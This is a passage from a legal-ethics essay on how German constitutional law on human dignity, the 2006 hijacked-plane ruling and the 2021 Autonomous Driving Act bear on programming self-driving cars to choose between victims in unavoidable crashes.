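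Rule 6 extends the concern about self-determination from crashes to automated driving as a whole. Introducing such systems may be an ethical duty if they can prevent harm, but a legal obligation to use them is questionable if it means submitting to technological imperatives. The rule also prohibits degrading the subject to "a mere network element". The German verb for "degrading" is the one the commission used about the passengers whom the state would have turned into instruments, so the members were evidently adapting the object formula. In this case, however, the person would lose the freedom to drive rather than their life.

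The members accepted that this freedom could lead to deaths. They wrote that there is no ethical rule that safety always comes before freedom, and that greater general safety alone cannot justify making automated systems compulsory. They also counted the enjoyment of driving among the things at stake. Lütge told TUM that engineers had told the commission that human intervention makes driving less safe, but he still thought people must be able to switch the automation off.

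This is hard to reconcile with the vaccination comparison. The members considered a legal obligation to be vaccinated acceptable because it lowers the general risk and is in everyone's interest. The same argument could support requiring people to use automated cars if they were much safer than human drivers. The commission could have argued that vaccination is over quickly, whereas compulsory automation would apply every time people travel, but it did not. Its two examples leave open how much loss of control a given gain in safety would justify.

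### The case without an agreed answer

The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many it can save. Suppose a car's brakes fail as three people cross a narrow street. If it continues straight ahead, it will kill all three, but if it steers slightly to one side, it will kill only one of them. Steering saves two people and endangers nobody who was safe before, so it is easier to defend than swerving onto the pavement and killing a fourth person.

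In a harder version, the car skids towards four people and must hit either the three on the left or the one on the right. All four are in danger, but the person on the right would survive if the car went left. The commission's description seems to cover both versions, although the first is the only one in which the victim loses nothing by the choice.

The members thought that demanding the option that kills the fewest people would be *vertretbar* ("justifiable"), the word they also used in rule 9. They admitted that they had not resolved the discussion satisfactorily or agreed on every point, and they recommended further study.

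Their hesitation is understandable, because the passengers on a hijacked plane and the people on the ground are all in immediate danger, but the Court refused to treat the passengers as already lost. An exception for everyone in danger would therefore again allow the argument for shooting down the plane, and the commission did not say how it would define a narrower one.

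## What is disputed in moving from aircraft to cars

Lawyers disagree about how much of the 2006 judgment applies to crash programming. Some think it rules out any program that counts victims. Others would let cars count victims, at least in some crashes. Some of this second group add that hijacked planes and runaway wagons are poor models for road traffic.

### From a ban on counting to a duty to count

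Most German legal scholars take Article 1(1) to forbid offsetting victims against one another, according to Lando Kirchmair in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. He cites Jutta Stender-Vorwachs and Hans Steege, who think a statute would violate dignity if it made a car rank its occupant's life below the lives of pedestrians or cyclists. In Austria, Iris Eisenberger rejects any algorithm that picks the option with the fewest deaths.

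*Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (Hilgendorf 2017) contains a detailed argument for the strict view by the criminal lawyer Jan Joerden, alongside Hilgendorf's own, more lenient view. Joerden imagines five people in a car that rolls out of a garage exit into the path of a self-driving car. The self-driving car cannot stop in time, but it could swerve onto the pavement, where it would kill a child. A human driver who swerved would act unlawfully, even if excused, so Joerden concludes that programmers must make the car drive on and kill the five.

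Joerden's conclusion needs two premises. The first is that nobody may weigh lives against each other, and the second is that a duty not to kill takes priority over a duty to rescue when the interests at stake are equal. The second is needed because the ban on weighing lives gives no reason to prefer either path, so only the priority of not acting supports keeping the car on course. For the same reason, Joerden rejects leaving the choice to a random generator. He compares this to letting chance decide whether a car drives through town at a legal 50 km/h or an illegal 100.

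Joerden has doubts about applying the ban on weighing lives to extreme cases, such as a hijacked plane heading for a nuclear power station beside a large city. He would keep the ban for peacetime and for relatively small differences in numbers, so it would still apply to car crashes. But an exception for catastrophes does not fit the Court's reasoning, in which the number of lives makes no difference.

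Hilgendorf agrees that killing an innocent person is always unlawful, but he thinks the law can still treat one wrong as worse than another. He imagines a programmer who hates people and makes a car kill as many of them as possible in every dilemma. If the number of deaths were legally irrelevant, nobody could object to this. He infers that if innocent people have to die, the law should require as few deaths as possible, though he limits this to people who were in equal danger beforehand.

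Much of this reappears in the commission's report, including Hilgendorf's comparison of crash software with airbags. The preface to his volume dates from November 2016, seven months before the report, so his influence on the commission is easier to trace than any influence from Di Fabio.

Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, goes further and argues that counting victims is compatible with both dignity and the right to life. In her view, the power to shoot down planes directly curtailed the passengers' right to life, whereas a crash algorithm distributes the risks of traffic to protect as many lives as possible. The state may choose such an algorithm to fulfil its duty to protect life. This choice does not treat anyone's life as worth less, because chance decides whether a person ends up in the larger or the smaller group.

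She points out that the state already distributes chances of survival through its rules for donor organs. The comparison supports her only up to a point, because a patient who does not get a liver dies of a disease they already had, while the child on the pavement was in no danger until the car swerved. Von Ungern-Sternberg also regards counting lives as permitted but not required. Kirchmair similarly thinks that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights neither prohibits nor requires it.

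Kirchmair mainly objects that the debate has borrowed its examples from people who were asking other questions. None of them was drafting a rule for millions of cars. The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson used runaway trams to find out why we judge very similar cases differently, and they took the right answer in each case for granted. German criminal lawyers wanted to know whether to punish someone afterwards. As early as 1915, Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can no longer stop and can only choose whom to hit, and he thought it obvious that the driver should go unpunished. Kirchmair thinks the commission was confused when it described Welzel's wagon as the "trolley problem".

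He makes a similar objection to the aircraft case. Shooting down a plane means deliberately killing everyone on board, whereas a car usually compares uncertain outcomes. Von Ungern-Sternberg gives the example of a swerve with an 85 per cent chance of injuring a pedestrian and a 55 per cent chance of killing them. The 2006 judgment leaves room for this distinction, since the danger from falling debris was not the Court's reason for striking down the law. But a 55 per cent chance of death for one particular pedestrian is much closer to a deliberate killing than to the ordinary risk of walking beside a road.

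Kirchmair finds some support in a European Court of Human Rights decision on the siege of a Moscow theatre, where Russian forces used a gas that also affected the hostages. The court held that using the gas did not violate the right to life, because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. He concedes that the gas was also meant to save them. A pedestrian on the pavement gets no such benefit from a swerve, unless the lower risk they faced before the crash counts as one.

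### When nobody knows who will die

The commission relied on that earlier benefit when it argued that a program can be in the interest of even its eventual victims. Joerden found the same argument in the article by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin and replied that someone who plants a time bomb cannot defend themselves by saying they did not know who would be walking past when it went off.

Anyone who replies that a bomb makes nobody safer concedes that not knowing the victims is not enough, and that the program must also benefit them. Joerden also objects to the comparison with vaccination, because nobody programs a vaccine to kill a particular person under defined conditions to save others. He adds that if the aim were really to lower everyone's risk, lower speed limits ought to have just as much support.

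When parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane, just as nobody knows who will be in a crash when a car is programmed. Supporters could have argued that the act lowered the risk for everyone who both flies and goes to stadiums. The commission could reply that a minister would still have had to decide about particular passengers, whereas nobody makes a new decision when a car crashes. But if parliament had instead ordered missiles that fire automatically at any plane meeting certain criteria, no minister would have had to decide either, and the Court seems very unlikely to have accepted such missiles just because they were programmed before the passengers boarded.

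So the argument depends heavily on the equal-reduction condition. To test it, suppose that in the same town of 500,000 car occupants and 500,000 pedestrians, a programme C lowers the occupants' yearly risk of dying from 40 to 20 in a million and the pedestrians' from 40 to 38. It brakes better, which helps everyone, but it also sometimes swerves onto the pavement, which each year saves four occupants and kills two pedestrians.

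| | Yearly risk for each car occupant | Yearly risk for each pedestrian | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 in a million | 40 in a million | 40 |
| Better braking only | 28 in a million | 34 in a million | 31 |
| Programme C (better braking and swerves) | 20 in a million | 38 in a million | 29 |

Programme C fails the literal condition whether one measures the reductions in absolute terms or as percentages. It passes only if the condition merely requires that everyone gain something.

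Even then, programme C passes only in comparison with today's traffic. It makes walking more dangerous than it would be with cars that have the same improved brakes but never swerve. Pedestrians have good reason to want the better brakes but not the swerves, and the overall figure combines the effects of both. If the condition is meant to ensure that the programme is in the interest of those it later kills, the fair comparison is with the same car without the swerves, and programme C fails.

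The result changes if people divide their time equally between driving and walking. Everyone's average risk is then 31 in a million with better braking and 29 with programme C, so the swerves benefit everyone. Kirchmair has a similar case in mind when he suggests, following the philosopher John Rawls, that road users should choose a rule without knowing which group they will be in. But children and people who cannot afford a car know that they will mostly be walking. Von Ungern-Sternberg's argument has the same limit, since she relies on the program not systematically favouring any group, and in the original town the people killed by the swerves are always pedestrians.

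Research on how cars plan their path addresses part of this problem. Kirchmair cites work by Noah Goodall and by Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues that replaces trolley cases with an ethics of risk. He and Norbert Paulo have called for more precise legal rules for planning algorithms. Such rules could specify how much risk a car may shift from one person to another in a single manoeuvre, but the equal-reduction condition concerns everyone's risk over many journeys. A car that meets some formula for fairness in each encounter could still leave pedestrians worse off over a year, so somebody would have to add up the results for each group.

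### Who acts

The Court's 2006 ruling concerned killing by the state itself. With a car, a company writes the program and the state approves the vehicle. That difference does not make a killing lawful, because private companies have no general power to sacrifice people either. The criminal lawyer Frank Peter Schuster, who argues in the carmakers' interest in Hilgendorf's volume, warns that programmers who deliberately make a car hit a cyclist rather than a group of children could be charged with manslaughter.

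More importantly, Schuster argues that a programmer acts whatever the car does. A railwayman can leave the points alone, but someone has to write the instruction to brake and stay in lane, just as they would an instruction to swerve. On a bend, "driving straight on" could mean following the road or letting momentum carry the car into a field. A programmer therefore cannot use the priority of not acting, on which Joerden's conclusion depends, to decide what to write.

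Joerden answers that nobody is obliged to program such a car. Schuster also sees this difficulty. He compares programmers to someone in the fatal crush at the 2010 Loveparade, a music festival, whom the crowd pushes forward until they must tread on one of two people on the ground. Unlike that person, programmers can stop working. But Hilgendorf is right that once the technology exists, refusing to approve it would also need a justification, particularly if it would save lives. Schuster's argument is a convincing objection to treating "straight on" as neutral, but it does not show that the choice should depend on the number of victims instead.

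The 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving increased the state's part in these decisions by writing crash priorities into § 1e of the Road Traffic Act. Paragraph 2, number 2 requires an accident-avoidance system that, in Kirchmair's translation, is "designed to avoid and reduce harm". If the car cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, the system must take into account the importance of each and put human life first. If human life is at risk either way, the system may not provide for "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

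The first requirement follows the commission's rule 2, the second follows rule 7, and the third follows the opening of rule 9. All three closely match the principles the government had promised in 2017 to make binding. Parliament left out rule 8's warning that no one can program a response to genuine dilemmas that is beyond ethical doubt. It also left out rule 9's ban on offsetting victims, its protection of uninvolved persons, and the equal-reduction condition. It did not require cars to save the greater number either. Kirchmair suspects that the commission's own disagreement made parliament cautious.

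A manufacturer could therefore argue that swerving into one person to spare three "reduces harm", and that the number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic. This is a reasonable reading of the wording alone. An opponent could reply that courts must interpret the statute in line with Article 1(1), which would reopen the dispute that parliament avoided. Approval might not protect the manufacturer either. Joerden thinks a law permitting such programs could create a defence in criminal law only if the law is constitutional.

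The Act's wording does not settle whether using personal characteristics to predict injuries counts as weighting. Von Ungern-Sternberg, writing before the Act, cites crash statistics in which a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old driver three times as likely as a 20-year-old. A car that tries to minimise deaths would use such figures and would often steer towards younger people and men. She accepts this because the car would be predicting injuries, not ranking the worth of lives, but she firmly rejects sparing the young because they have longer to live.

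A 2022 decree added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Under this rule, if protecting the occupants would endanger other people, the car may not protect those people less than the occupants. Customers probably would not have demanded such a rule. In surveys that von Ungern-Sternberg cites, people approved of cars that sacrifice their occupants for the greater good but preferred to buy cars that protect their occupants.

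The decree mentions uninvolved third parties only to prevent cars from putting their own occupants first. It does not cover a car that spares three pedestrians in the road by hitting one on the pavement. An EU regulation of August 2022 on fully automated vehicles has similar rules on personal characteristics and occupants. It requires cars to minimise risks to everyone's safety, but does not specify whether this means sacrificing the smaller group.

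Kirchmair thinks parliament should have decided whether cars must compare the number of people at risk. Banning the comparison lets the larger group die, while requiring it makes parliament share responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group. Saying nothing leaves the choice to private companies, which he thinks should not make it. There is still a case for parliament's caution, because a statute ordering cars to sacrifice the smaller group would resemble the 2005 law much more closely than § 1e does. But the state also approves the cars, so it cannot disclaim all responsibility for the manufacturers' choices.

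### People already in danger

Hilgendorf proposes an answer to the question the commission could not agree on. In his version, three children run in front of a car, which can hit all three, two of them or only one. He thinks both ethics and law require it to hit only one. In another example, three injured people lie in the road and a fourth stands at the roadside. He thinks the car should not swerve, even though three people will die instead of one, because swerving would take away the fourth person's better chance of survival. He admits that public morality is not entirely clear on this.

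His position on the children has the odd consequence that the law can require an act that is also legally wrong. He accepts this in a similar case. If a plane is about to crash, he thinks the pilot has a legal duty to bring it down where few people live, but those people may shoot it down in self-defence. Treating the pilot's act as a wrong at least preserves the victims' rights, since nobody expects them to accept their deaths for the benefit of others.

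The hijacked plane is as much a problem for Hilgendorf's principle as it was for the exception the commission considered. The best reply is that the air force can choose not to attack, whereas the car will hit one of the children whatever its programmers do. Schuster's point about programmers therefore helps Hilgendorf too, since it explains why the number of people harmed might matter when a car cannot avoid hitting someone, even if it does not justify attacking a plane.

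Kirchmair suggests that all road users, unlike airline passengers and the spectators in a stadium, could form one community of risk because they face similar dangers every day. Hilgendorf's fourth person would then belong to the same community as the three in the road, and a rule favouring the larger group might be fair to all of them. But this stretches the idea of shared danger too far, because accepting that a driver may lose control is different from accepting that a car may steer towards you at a bus stop because it is less crowded than the road. If everyone near a road counts as involved, the commission's protection of uninvolved persons covers almost nobody.

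Von Ungern-Sternberg mentions a more practical option, which she considers constitutional but not compulsory. The law could divide the street into zones of risk and forbid self-driving cars to leave their lane, or at least the road, in a dilemma situation. Pedestrians on the pavement would then be about as safe from these manoeuvres as people standing beside a railway line, and the car would not have to work out who is involved. In the example town, this rule would make programme C equivalent to the car that only brakes better, and two more people would die each year. The rule would not help in the case of the three children, who are all in the road.
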